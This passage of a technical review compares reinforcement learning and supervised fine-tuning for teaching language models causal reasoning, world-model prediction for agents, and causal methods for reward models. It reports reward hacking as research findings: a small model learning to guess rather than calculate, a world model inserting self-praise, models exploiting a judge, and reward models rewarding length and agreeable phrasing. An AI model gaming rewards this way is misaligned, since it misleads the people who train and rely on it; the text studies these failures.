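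Another test removed the instruction that names the quantity to calculate, such as "Consider the average treatment effect," so the model had to work it out from the question. PPO and GRPO averaged 89.6%, 3.2 points below their score on CaLM, while SFT fell 30.7 points to 39.5%.

Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the errors by type helps explain this drop. SFT models rarely made arithmetic errors. They more often chose the wrong variables to adjust for. On questions about the natural direct effect, the part of a treatment's effect that doesn't pass through an intermediate variable, this mistake made 43% of the SFT model's answers wrong on CaLM and 73% without the instruction. For GRPO, the figures were 8% and 7%.

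GRPO's robustness depended partly on the reward and the training questions. The reward included points for laying out the reasoning in a set format. Without those points, the model scored 94.1% on CaLM but only 65.1% with the instruction removed. The researchers call the decline marginal, which is fair for the other tests but not for this one. When the training questions all had meaningful variable names, the scores were 89.1% and 52.7%. The meaningless names and randomly drawn relations in the full dataset seem to have stopped the model from relying on what the names suggested.

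GRPO also beat SFT on CaLM with other base models, by 86.1% to 56.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 91.6% to 72.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The lead was smaller for Mistral-7B (51.1% to 41.1%). On that model, SFT did better than GRPO when the questions contained irrelevant data (42.1% to 36.3%).

### Why the model beat o3

OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model from 2025, scored 55.4% on CaLM, compared with 93.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues built the smaller model's training data by replicating the way CaLM's questions were made, so that model was trained on the same seven types of question, with the same templates and answer conventions. Because o3 had no such preparation, the gap doesn't show that the smaller model is better at causal reasoning.

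These conventions seem to matter a great deal. The 14-billion-parameter model got 1.4% of the questions about necessity right before any training and 78.8% after the cold start. A short round of SFT probably didn't create that much causal understanding, so a large part of the gain must come from learning what kind of answer the benchmark requires. Qwen3-235B scored 0.4% on average treatment effects, while the smaller Llama-3.3-70B scored 57.2%. That also looks more like a problem with the format than with the reasoning.

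The answer key may also be unreliable. In the earlier traffic example, the key lists "yes" when the right answer is "no". The question is about the effect of treatment on the treated, meaning the effect on those who actually received the treatment. The mistake comes from combining a general question template with a general formula, so it could affect every question of this type. On these questions, the GRPO model scored 90%, o3 30% and the full DeepSeek-R1 22%. If the key were reversed, a solver that reasoned correctly would lose marks, and training would teach a model to reverse its answers.

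In the rephrased version of the traffic example, the question is whether a high appearance would have become *less* likely, which makes the key's "yes" correct. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.2 points higher on the rephrased benchmark than on the original, even though the rephrasing was supposed to preserve the meaning. Corrections like this would explain the increase, but one printed example can't show that they caused it.

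The ranking is the same without these questions, with GRPO averaging 94%, SFT 74% and o3 60%. However, the paper presents the traffic question both as an example of the training data and as the original version of a test question. This may be just a convenient illustration, but it leaves some doubt about how well the researchers separated the training and test data.

The comparison between training methods is fairer than the comparison with o3, because every method had the cold start and the same 3,500 questions. It shows that rewards were very effective at teaching this family of problems. Testing the trained model on causal questions written by another group, with different conventions, would better measure how general the skill is.

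### When the model has nothing to reinforce

Lu and colleagues found clearer limits to RLVR. Each of their questions describes a complete causal system of ten binary variables and asks for a probability. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,000 questions from one level of Pearl's hierarchy at a time. The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning, while the SFT models learned to give only the final probabilities. They tested the models on new systems and excluded questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer.

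| Level | Model | Reasoning, before training | RLVR | Answer-only SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0 | 90.4 | 58.2 |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| Association | 3B | 7.2 | 26.3 | 36.0 |
| Association | 7B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| Association | 32B | 58.7 | 78.0 | 48.0 |
| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
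| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 18.1 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) outperformed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on association and intervention in models with 7 billion or more parameters. SFT did better at 3 billion parameters, and neither method did well on counterfactuals.

Rewards for correct answers can backfire. The 3B model's score rose because it learned to answer without calculating. Before training, it usually tried to calculate, but o4-mini found derivation errors in 80% of a sample of its solutions to intervention questions. After RLVR, 80% of its solutions contained no explicit calculation, up from 36%. If a model's calculations nearly always fail and its guesses sometimes succeed, GRPO gives the guesses the higher advantage.

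The 7B model initially solved enough problems for the rewards to improve its reasoning. On intervention questions, the share of its solutions with derivation errors fell from 40% to 16%. The model also changed how it handled large systems. To find the probability of a variable, a solver has to average over the possible values of its causes, and of their causes in turn. It can do this in one long sum or remove one or two variables at a time. On the hardest intervention questions, the share of solutions that used the step-by-step method rose from 40% to 97.5%. The model was not shown this method during the RLVR training, but it already used it sometimes, and the rewards made it more common.

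The smallest model in the programming study, with 1.5 billion parameters, fits this pattern. It scored 44.4% on familiar programs after SFT and 20.2% after RLVR. A model that rarely succeeds on its own has more to learn from worked solutions.

### Different problems under the name "counterfactual"

RLVR improved counterfactual reasoning for Vashishtha and colleagues but mostly failed for Lu and colleagues, even though both trained Qwen2.5 models. The results probably differ because the problems do. The programming exercises used by Vashishtha and colleagues require working backwards through a short function, usually to find one hidden number. Lu and colleagues used ten-variable systems, where the model has to work out probabilities for many hidden random values, average over them, and give an answer within one percentage point of the correct one.

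The standard method for the second kind of problem is a twin network. The solver makes two copies of the causal system that share the same random inputs, then puts the observation in one copy and the intervention in the other. Lu and colleagues saw no attempt to do this in the solutions they read, before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt didn't help. GRPO can't reinforce a strategy that never appears in a successful attempt.

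The training questions may have made this worse. Of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions, only 712 remained after the researchers removed those where the observation or intervention had no measurable effect. The 7B model trained with RLVR got 66% of the full set right but only 14% of the 712. The training set came from the same generator, without this filter. If it had a similar mix, the model could have earned most of its rewards without any counterfactual reasoning. Still, training on counterfactual questions raised its score on intervention questions from 51% to 86%.

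Results on an easier set of counterfactuals support this explanation. The 790 questions come from CLadder, an earlier benchmark, and each involves three or four variables, with no randomness in how causes produce effects. After training on the hard counterfactual questions, the 7B model scored 85% with RLVR and 61% with SFT. Even the 3B model did better with RLVR, scoring 64% compared with 49% for SFT.

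CauGym's counterfactual questions supply the probabilities needed for the answer, so the solver has to choose the right formula and fill it in, but doesn't have to infer the hidden facts of an individual case. GRPO's high scores on these questions are therefore compatible with its failure on ten-variable counterfactuals.

The comparison also depends on how strictly the researchers mark the answers. Lu and colleagues found that SFT models were often approximately right when they allowed larger errors. A strict tolerance therefore favours RLVR, whose models calculate more precisely. An approximate answer might be good enough for a clinic that wants to know whether a treatment helps.

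### How much comes from the reasoning

In the main comparison by Lu and colleagues, the models differ both in training method and in whether they write out their reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the untrained model with reasoning scored 89.4% on intervention questions, compared with 69.8% for the SFT model. So part of RLVR's advantage comes from writing out the steps.

The researchers ran a further experiment to separate the two. The untrained 7B model wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and SFT then taught it to reproduce the correct ones:

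| 7B model | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, before training | 51.0 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| SFT on answers only | 58.2 | 40.4 | 15.3 |
| SFT on its own correct solutions | 75.8 | 40.4 | 10.3 |
| RLVR | 90.4 | 57.4 | 13.6 |

Adding the reasoning to SFT closed a little over half of the 32-point gap between answer-only SFT and RLVR on intervention questions, but none of the gap on association questions. RLVR scored higher than SFT on correct solutions on both types of question, except when models trained on intervention questions were tested on association questions. In that case, SFT on correct solutions scored 42.1% and RLVR 39.7%.

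One of several possible causes of the remaining gap is that RLVR used more attempts. The SFT data came from 256,000 attempts, all by the untrained model. RLVR ran for 7,500 steps with 8 questions per step and 32 attempts per question, for a total of 1.92 million, and most of these came from a model that had already improved. The comparison therefore doesn't show what RLVR would achieve with the same amount of computation as SFT.

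Another possible cause is the weight each method gives to hard questions. Suppose a model solves an easy question in 30 of 32 attempts and a hard one in one of 32. SFT on correct solutions then trains on 30 examples from the easy question and one from the hard one. Under GRPO, if every attempt is formatted correctly, each success on the easy question has an advantage of 0.05, while the single success on the hard question has 0.775. This might be why the gap was widest on the hardest intervention questions, where RLVR scored 58.6% and SFT on correct solutions 21.6%. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, which this form of SFT discards.

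The other two projects train SFT on full solutions from a stronger model, so a lack of reasoning in the training data can't explain their results. But a stronger model may write solutions that a small model wouldn't produce itself, and neither project tests SFT on the small model's own correct attempts. Chen and colleagues also report using LoRA for SFT, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but they don't say whether they used it for GRPO. If GRPO trained all the weights, that would be another difference between the methods.

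The poor result for DPO may have a similar explanation. A 671-billion-parameter model wrote both the better and the worse solutions, so the pairs contained that model's mistakes rather than the student's own. Hüyük and colleagues trained Phi-3 with DPO on its own right and wrong answers to the candy puzzle and related problems, and DPO did about as well as SFT in many of their tests. DPO might do better on CauGym with pairs from the 14-billion-parameter model itself, especially if the researchers collected new pairs as the model improved.

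### When rewards are worth adding

The evidence supports using rewards after worked solutions, not as a replacement for them. Worked solutions are most useful when a model almost never succeeds, because GRPO then has nothing to reinforce, or reinforces guessing. Once the model succeeds some of the time, rewards lead it to use its better strategies more often and more accurately. In these projects, the resulting skill also generalized better to changes in wording, program structure or the size of the causal system.

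If a model can answer a question correctly while ignoring the intervention, rewarding correct answers doesn't teach it to take the intervention into account. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it also doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning produced that answer.

It is less clear that rewards as such are responsible for the improvement. They came together with more attempts, fresh attempts from an improving model, lessons from failure and a greater emphasis on hard questions. A like-for-like experiment would start from one model and one set of questions, allow each method the same total computation, and compare five kinds of training:

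- SFT on a stronger model's solutions.
- SFT on the model's own correct solutions, all written before training.
- SFT on its own correct solutions, with new ones written after each round.
- DPO on its own right and wrong solutions, also renewed after each round.
- GRPO.

If regenerating the correct solutions brought SFT up to GRPO's level, the benefit would come from training on fresh solutions, and developers could get it without reinforcement learning. If DPO caught up but SFT did not, the likely reason would be that DPO also learns from incorrect solutions. If GRPO stayed ahead of both, mainly on hard questions, the next step would be to test whether giving those questions more weight in SFT closed the gap.

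The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with models that initially solve different shares of the questions, such as 1%, 10% and 50%. Initial success rates tend to be near the bottom of that range both for small models and for hard counterfactuals, so the current results can't separate the effect of model size from that of initial success. A solver that ignores the observation or the intervention should get every training question wrong. The final test should come from another group, and every model should see a few examples to learn the answer format.

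The test should also record the share of questions that each model solves at least once in many attempts. After CauSim's training, first-attempt accuracy on outside problems rose much more than this share did. If GRPO had the same effect, it would mainly be making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If the GRPO-trained model solved questions that the original model never solved in hundreds of attempts, that would be better evidence that rewards can teach new causal reasoning.

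## Training a model to predict the results of its own actions

Rewarding a model for correct answers requires an answer key, which most real decisions lack, but every action has a result that the model can learn to predict. An agent (a model that acts through commands, tool calls or messages) can predict what a command will return, run it and compare the two. The strongest argument for this training signal is that the model makes the intervention itself and the result comes from the environment rather than from a writer or grader. The signal is also plentiful, because an agent that fails a task after 30 steps has seen the results of 30 actions, even though it receives only one failing grade.

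A world model predicts what follows from a state and an action. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that agents need one where real attempts are slow or risky. Trial and error works well in games, mathematics and short coding problems, but a single action in machine learning engineering can take days, and a mistake in someone's live account may be irreversible. Yang proposes that agents practise mostly inside a learned world model, act in reality occasionally, and use each real result to correct both the world model and the agent.

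### The training objective

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, give the standard objective. Let s be the current state as the agent sees it, a the action and s′ the next state, all written as text. Training minimizes the average over recorded steps of

−log p(s′ | s, a)

This is ordinary next-word prediction, applied to the environment's replies.

To choose an action, an agent needs P(s′ | s, do(a)), but the records give P(s′ | s, a). As with the expert and the two doors, the two probabilities can differ if whoever chose the action knew something relevant that isn't included in s.

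### Matching the words or the meaning

Suppose an agent in a simulated house goes to a side table and the environment replies, "On the sidetable you see a mug, a pepper shaker, and a tomato." A model that predicted "The table holds a tomato, a mug and some pepper" was nearly right, but the standard objective penalizes it for the wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards the meaning instead:

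1. The model acts in the environment, and each step becomes a record of the history, the action and the next state.
2. A helper model, trained on a tenth of the records, tries to predict the rest. The researchers discard about 90% of the records that it finds easy.
3. The main model reasons about each remaining action and writes the state it expects.
4. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, compares the predicted state with the real one. The reward is 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise, and GRPO makes the rewarded predictions more likely.

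The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, and on τ² Bench, where the agent resolves a simulated customer's problem using tools. They started from Qwen2.5-7B for the first and Qwen3-8B for the second. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
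| SFT on next states | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for next-state meaning | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| SFT on next states, then task success | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Next-state meaning, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict results made the models better at choosing actions, although the training didn't indicate which actions were good. The format-only control used the same data and amount of training, so neither extra practice nor tidier output explains most of the gain. The share of invalid tool calls on τ² Bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, but on ALFWorld, rewarding task success directly helped far more than training on prediction alone.

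The SFT model lost more of its earlier knowledge than the model rewarded for meaning. After training on ALFWorld, the SFT model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3% to 67.2%, while the other model's fell to 74.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the SFT model's score fell from 32.8% to 25.3%, and the other model's fell to 28.8%. The differences were smaller after training on τ² Bench. SFT also changed more of the network's weights. The researchers attribute the milder forgetting under reinforcement learning to training on the model's own outputs.

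These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewarding meaning, because the SFT model predicted the next state without reasoning first. The method was also fragile with the weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. About 43% of that model's actions were invalid when it took them, and its success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9% when the researchers kept all the easy records. Success also fell, to 3.6%, when they replaced the embedding comparison with a language model judge that gave partial credit. The judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses.

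A reward for similar meaning can also miss a causally important difference. "The door is locked" and "The door is unlocked" share nearly all their content but require different next steps. When a result is uncertain, an all-or-nothing reward favours predicting the most likely outcome. If an action causes a crash 40% of the time, the model earns the most reward by always predicting "no crash", whereas the standard objective trains it to assign a crash a 40% probability.

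### Predicting terminals, tools and screens

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies next-state training on a much larger scale, drawing on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The environments include terminals, search engines, software projects and phone screens described in text. Training has three stages:

- Continued pretraining on recorded interactions and specialist texts, with the standard objective. Replies that merely echo the command count for little.
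- SFT on 7,094 examples that reason about what an action will do before giving the environment's reply.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model compares each predicted reply with the real one. Programs that check facts exactly supply a tenth of the reward, partly because the model had learned to put self-praise in its predictions, such as claims that an operation had succeeded.

On 2,170 test cases, the larger of the two models scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before this training and slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3.

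To test whether learning to predict helps a model act, the researchers took a 35-billion-parameter model with no prior world-model training and gave it only the reinforcement learning stage. They then tested it on agent tasks without further training. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On Claw-Eval, which uses a kind of environment that was not in the training, it rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

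In one task, a mail server had to pass messages to a mailing-list program but rejected the address as unknown. Before training, the model predicted that the server would choose a route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, which worked.

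The researchers also compared explicit predictions in the model's reasoning on Terminal-Bench with what the terminal returned. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. These figures cover only turns where the model chose to predict, so the two versions were not predicting the same events. The transfer experiment also has no counterpart to the format-only control, so some of the gain may come from general practice in careful reasoning. When the researchers trained a model on terminal data alone, its predictions about search engines and software tools improved within ten training steps. That seems very little training for learning how those systems work, but it could be enough to learn what the judge prefers.

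### Penalizing wrong forecasts and keeping failures

Instead of training prediction first, developers can require a forecast before every action. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, do this for molecule design. The model proposes a molecule and predicts its properties, and then a program calculates them. If q is the molecule's overall score and D is the error in the forecast, the reward for that step is

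(1 − α) · q + α · (1 − D)

where α sets how much the forecast counts. Suppose α is 0.5. A molecule that scores 0.8 with a forecast error of 0.5 earns 0.65, while one that scores 0.7 with an error of 0.1 earns 0.80. A large α can therefore favour a predictable molecule over a better one. The reward for a whole attempt is that of its best step, so wrong forecasts at other steps cost nothing.

Most of the benefit came from asking for forecasts, even without training. An agent based on Qwen3-8B had an average best score of 4.071 without forecasts and 4.329 with them. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 4.385, but scores varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the extra gain is uncertain. The model apparently had useful knowledge about molecules that it didn't apply until it had to make a forecast.

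Forecasts are especially useful for avoiding failures, which a model can't learn to predict from successes alone. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine learning program will print when it runs, including error messages and its validation score. Of the 497,056 programs in the training data, 52.3% crashed and 7.0% ran out of time. The researchers kept these runs because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs.

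On new programs for familiar tasks, the model's prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model given only a prompt. Copying the output of the most similar training program gave 28.0%, so the model had learned more than which programs resemble each other. It predicted every syntax error, which is visible in the code, though these made up only 8% of the crashes in training. It did worst on timeouts, which require estimating the running time. When an agent used these predictions to decide which programs to run, its average position on the tasks' leaderboards rose from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and the 52nd, depending on the search method.

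For graphical interfaces, *Qwen-AgentWorld* instead removes steps where the screen didn't effectively change. These steps usually reflect a slow system, and the researchers wanted to stop the model from simply copying the previous screen. But selecting records by their results can distort what a model learns about an action. If a button does nothing one time in five and the data omit those cases, the model will learn that the button always works.

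### Why restarts seem to cause crashes

As in the clinic example, better prediction of recorded results can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a company has logs from 1,000 server checks made by agents. In 200 of the checks, the server was already failing, which the agents could see on a dashboard that isn't included in the logs. The agents restarted 150 of the failing servers, missed the other 50 by chance, and never restarted a healthy one.

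| Server | Restarted | Of these, crashed | Not restarted | Of these, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 150 | 60 (40%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Healthy | 0 | n/a | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All | 150 | 60 (40%) | 850 | 80 (9%) |

Restarting a failing server halves its risk of crashing. But a model trained on the logs learns that 40% of restarts precede a crash, compared with 9% of decisions to leave a server alone. If the model treated these figures as the effects of each action and stopped all restarts, the overall crash rate would rise from 14% to 20%.

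Adding the dashboard to the state corrects this error, just as recording severity did at the clinic. But the model still can't learn what happens when someone restarts a healthy server, since the logs contain no such case. The adjustment formula doesn't help either, because one of the probabilities it needs is missing.

Now let a coin flip decide each restart, and suppose that restarting a healthy server leads to a crash 8% of the time. Even if the dashboard stays hidden, the comparison comes out right:

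P(crash | do(restart)) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8% = 14.4%

P(crash | do(no restart)) = 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

If the records also include the dashboard, the company can learn from them that the best rule is to restart only failing servers, which gives a crash rate of 12%. The company could randomize the decision in only a small share of checks and record which ones. Logs from agents with different habits would also help, provided that the difference in habits is unrelated to the state of their servers.

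The projects above differ in how exposed they are to this error. Li and colleagues' program calculates a molecule's score from the molecule alone, so there is no hidden state. Ko and colleagues give their model the whole program, the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit, which leaves out little that could have influenced both the choice of program and its result. *Reinforcement World Model Learning* uses the model's own actions. This gives the same protection as retraining a model on its own games, provided the model has the same history when it predicts as when it acted.

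The risk is greater for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, whose pretraining data include public recordings of terminal sessions. People may have typed those commands because of something the recording doesn't show. The benchmark would not reveal the resulting errors, because it compares predictions with the results of actions that capable agents chose during ordinary tasks.

### Choosing informative experiments

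An agent that learns from its own actions can also fail to correct a false belief. If it wrongly believes that restarting servers causes crashes, it will stop restarting them and won't see evidence against the belief. It therefore sometimes has to choose an action in order to learn from its result.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* trains a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to make such choices. The causal graph is known, and a set of small neural networks, called the learner, has to work out how strongly and in what way each variable depends on its causes. Each round of training has three steps:

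1. The language model reads the graph, the learner's current errors and the recent experiments, then proposes four interventions, such as do(X₂ = 1.3).
2. For each proposal, a program obtains data from the true system under that intervention, trains a copy of the learner on it and measures how much the error falls. Small bonuses favour poorly understood variables and variety.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring proposals become the better and worse answers in a DPO pair. The real learner then trains on the results of the best one.

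Pairs of proposals suit this task because the learner gains less from each experiment as it improves. The average gain fell about 500-fold during training, but the ranking of proposals stayed fairly stable. If four proposals first reduce the error by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and later by a five-hundredth of those amounts, they produce the same pair both times. PPO, which has to estimate the size of the rewards, did much worse with the same reward signal.

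In a system of five variables, the learner's median final error was 0.61 with the trained model, 2.21 with random experiments, and 1.99 with a statistical method that picks the experiment with the highest expected information. The trained model directed 99.8% of its interventions at the two causes of the variable that was hardest to learn. This concentration may be a drawback, since one of the five runs went badly because the learner failed on a relationship in a separate part of the system, where the model rarely intervened.

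The comparison counts one experiment per round, but making the preference pair requires data from all four proposals, which would mean four experiments in a real laboratory. Still, choosing the best of four random proposals only reduced the error to 2.10, so the trained model's proposals account for most of the improvement. The language model learned which experiments to propose, while the small networks learned the causal effects themselves.

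Ko and colleagues encourage exploration more simply, by adding a bonus for uncertain predictions when their agent picks a program to run. The average leaderboard percentile was 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it.

### Mistakes in the simulator

A world model's errors matter more when an agent plans or trains inside it, because they build up over a chain of predicted steps. Liu and colleagues therefore let the agent decide how many steps to imagine. When they train the agent with reinforcement learning, they also subtract a small penalty from its reward for each imagined step. Imagining ahead raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 17% to 36% even when the agent wasn't trained.

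Ko and colleagues run a program for real when their model's confidence in its prediction is low, or when the predicted score would be a new best. This reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, mostly without lowering the agent's results. The check on new best scores is important because an agent that searches for the highest predicted score will tend to find cases where the model overestimates the score.

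An agent can also learn habits that suit the simulator better than the world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulated a search engine whose result summaries deliberately left out the full answer. Agents trained there went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while agents trained with a real search engine dropped to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. The simulated training led to a higher score on a real search benchmark (50.3% against 45.6%), so the habit of opening more pages was useful. But an accidental omission could teach an agent something false about its environment in the same way. When the researchers simulated software tools without detailed instructions about how the tools should respond, training did not improve scores on one of two benchmarks and improved them only slightly on the other.

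### Predicting actions that nobody has tried

These projects show that training on the results of actions can improve both prediction and task success, sometimes in environments that weren't in the training data. They don't show that a model can correctly predict the effects of kinds of actions missing from its data, or of actions that earlier agents took only for reasons the data doesn't record.

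Ko and colleagues' results come closest, since every new program is an action that nobody has tried. But the test programs were for the same tasks as the training programs. On three other tasks, which were left out of training, the match with real output was 53.3%, still higher than the best prompted model's 42.1%. This is evidence that some knowledge transfers to new tasks, though the actions were of a familiar kind.

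Researchers could turn the server example into a direct test by simulating it. They would give the actions invented names and train copies of one model on equal numbers of records, with the dashboard hidden, with it visible, or with a coin flip deciding a tenth of the restarts. Each model would then estimate the chance of a crash after a script restarts a randomly chosen server, and the researchers would check the estimate by running the simulation. The true figure is 14.4%, so a model that answers 40% but perfectly predicts logs like those it was trained on has learned when agents restart servers rather than what restarting does.

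A harder question would be about an action that isn't in the records, such as undoing a software update. The records would show separately that the update fills up the memory and that full memory causes crashes. A model that had learned these mechanisms could infer that undoing the update prevents crashes, but one that had learned only which results follow which actions would have no basis for an answer.

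## What human feedback can teach about causes

An agent that runs a command sees the result, but a model that recommends a television usually doesn't find out whether the customer was happy with it. People can supply some of the missing information. When they choose between two answers, their choice is evidence about what makes people prefer an answer. If they explain the choice, they also name what they see as its cause. When they judge an answer after seeing what it led to, their judgment can also reflect the answer's effects.

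### What a comparison measures

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Comparisons can therefore show that one piece of advice is better than another, but not that either is safe to follow.

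Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison as an experiment on the rater. The treatment is the prompt with its two responses, and the outcome is her choice. A reward model has to predict what she would have chosen if she had seen other texts. They list assumptions that together make this possible:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the rater makes when she sees those texts.
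- No confounding: nothing influences both which texts a rater sees and what she prefers.
- Latent sufficiency: a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone, determines the rewards.
- Latent positivity: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

A fifth assumption, plain positivity, would require every possible combination of texts to have some chance of appearing. No dataset comes close to covering every combination, so the two assumptions about features replace this one.

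Even if the assumptions hold, they only let us identify the effect of a text on a rater's choice. Her choice is evidence about whether the advice works only to the extent that she can judge whether it does.

The no-confounding assumption often fails because many companies collect comparisons from users who write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions and like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that specialized questions call for jargon, and then give a high score to an answer that a patient can't understand. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this confounding, although raters will still have different tastes.

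Researchers tested whether reward models can separate a rater's aim from the type of prompt. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness, with different kinds of prompts for each. An augmented version adds synthetic labels that judge each kind of response by the other aim. The researchers told the reward models which aim each label reflected, and varied how often the aim matched the kind of prompt. When the two always matched in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on mismatched examples, close to chance. Telling a model the rater's aim is therefore not enough if each aim always appears with the same kind of prompt. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches, and rose further in designs that processed the text separately from the aim.

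### How a reward model learns to credit length

The same thing can happen with two features of an answer. Suppose raters care about accuracy but not length, and prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 88% of the time. In the training data, every accurate answer happens to be long and every inaccurate one short. If the reward is

r = a × accuracy + b × length

with each feature equal to 0 or 1, the recorded choices show only that a + b = 2. The correct solution is a = 2 and b = 0, but a = 1 and b = 1 fits equally well. Under the second solution, padding an inaccurate answer raises its score by one point. The reward model would predict that 73% of raters prefer the padded version, when in fact they have no preference. A language model trained on this reward would learn to pad its answers.

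A reward model may learn to favor long answers even though real data contain some short accurate ones, because length is much easier to detect than accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons between a long answer and a short one, only the long answer is accurate in 800, only the short one is accurate in 100, and the two are equally accurate in the other 100. If raters always choose the more accurate answer and toss a coin when the two are equally accurate, the long answer wins 850 times on average. A reward model that can't detect accuracy will fit these choices best by giving long answers an extra log(850/150), or about 1.7 points.

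Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a similar effect using truthfulness and instruction-following. They calculated preferences from a known formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight, and hid the two features from the reward model. On test answers where the features were negatively correlated, the model's accuracy was 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their training correlation was 0.9. On new answers with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy was similar in both cases (69.3% and 67.6%), so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63.

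Varying one feature at a time separates the effects of accuracy and length on raters' preferences. A researcher can make one fact in a long, accurate answer false without changing the answer's length. If raters prefer the original 88% of the time, the weight on accuracy, a, must be 2. The researcher can then pad an answer without adding information. If raters are indifferent, the weight on length, b, must be 0. Each edit is an intervention on the answer, so comparing the two versions shows how the edit affects raters.

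### Training on edited answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automate this with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer.
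3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these along with the original data.

The ties are needed because the rewrites are imperfect. Adding a missing fact also makes an answer longer, so the reward model could still learn to reward length. Pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question makes both useless but keeps the difference in length, so labelling them a tie teaches the model not to score an answer higher just for being longer.

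RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers directly, Crome scored 87.8%, ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, scored 82.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions in several of the other comparisons.

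On reWordBench, which rewords text or adds irrelevant material without changing the meaning, the same Crome model beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy was still 19.8% lower in relative terms than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Crome's lead on reworded answers therefore comes mainly from its higher overall accuracy, and only slightly from greater resistance to rewording.

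Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers from a fixed language model. When each reward model chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better 45% of the time, the ordinary reward model's pick better 22% of the time, and the two as tied in the remaining cases. The researchers did not train a language model on Crome's scores, which would be a harder test because the language model could learn to produce answers that exploit Crome's remaining errors.

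### Penalizing unwanted features

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) name an unwanted feature, such as length, and group the answers by it. Training then penalizes any difference between the groups' score distributions. This method avoids rewriting answers, which the researchers consider very hard to do well.

This can penalize a correct reward model, because if long answers are more accurate on average, they should get higher scores. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, so long answers can still score higher overall if raters prefer them more often.

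Unlike Srivastava and colleagues, Wang and colleagues went on to train language models with PPO. In one test, 80% of the preferred answers in the training data began with "Yes, you are right." After training with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 93% of the test questions. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 63% and the second to 20%. But the user's suggestion is correct in the question template they give, so agreeing with it is honest. The result shows that the penalty suppressed a phrase, not that the model stopped agreeing with false claims.

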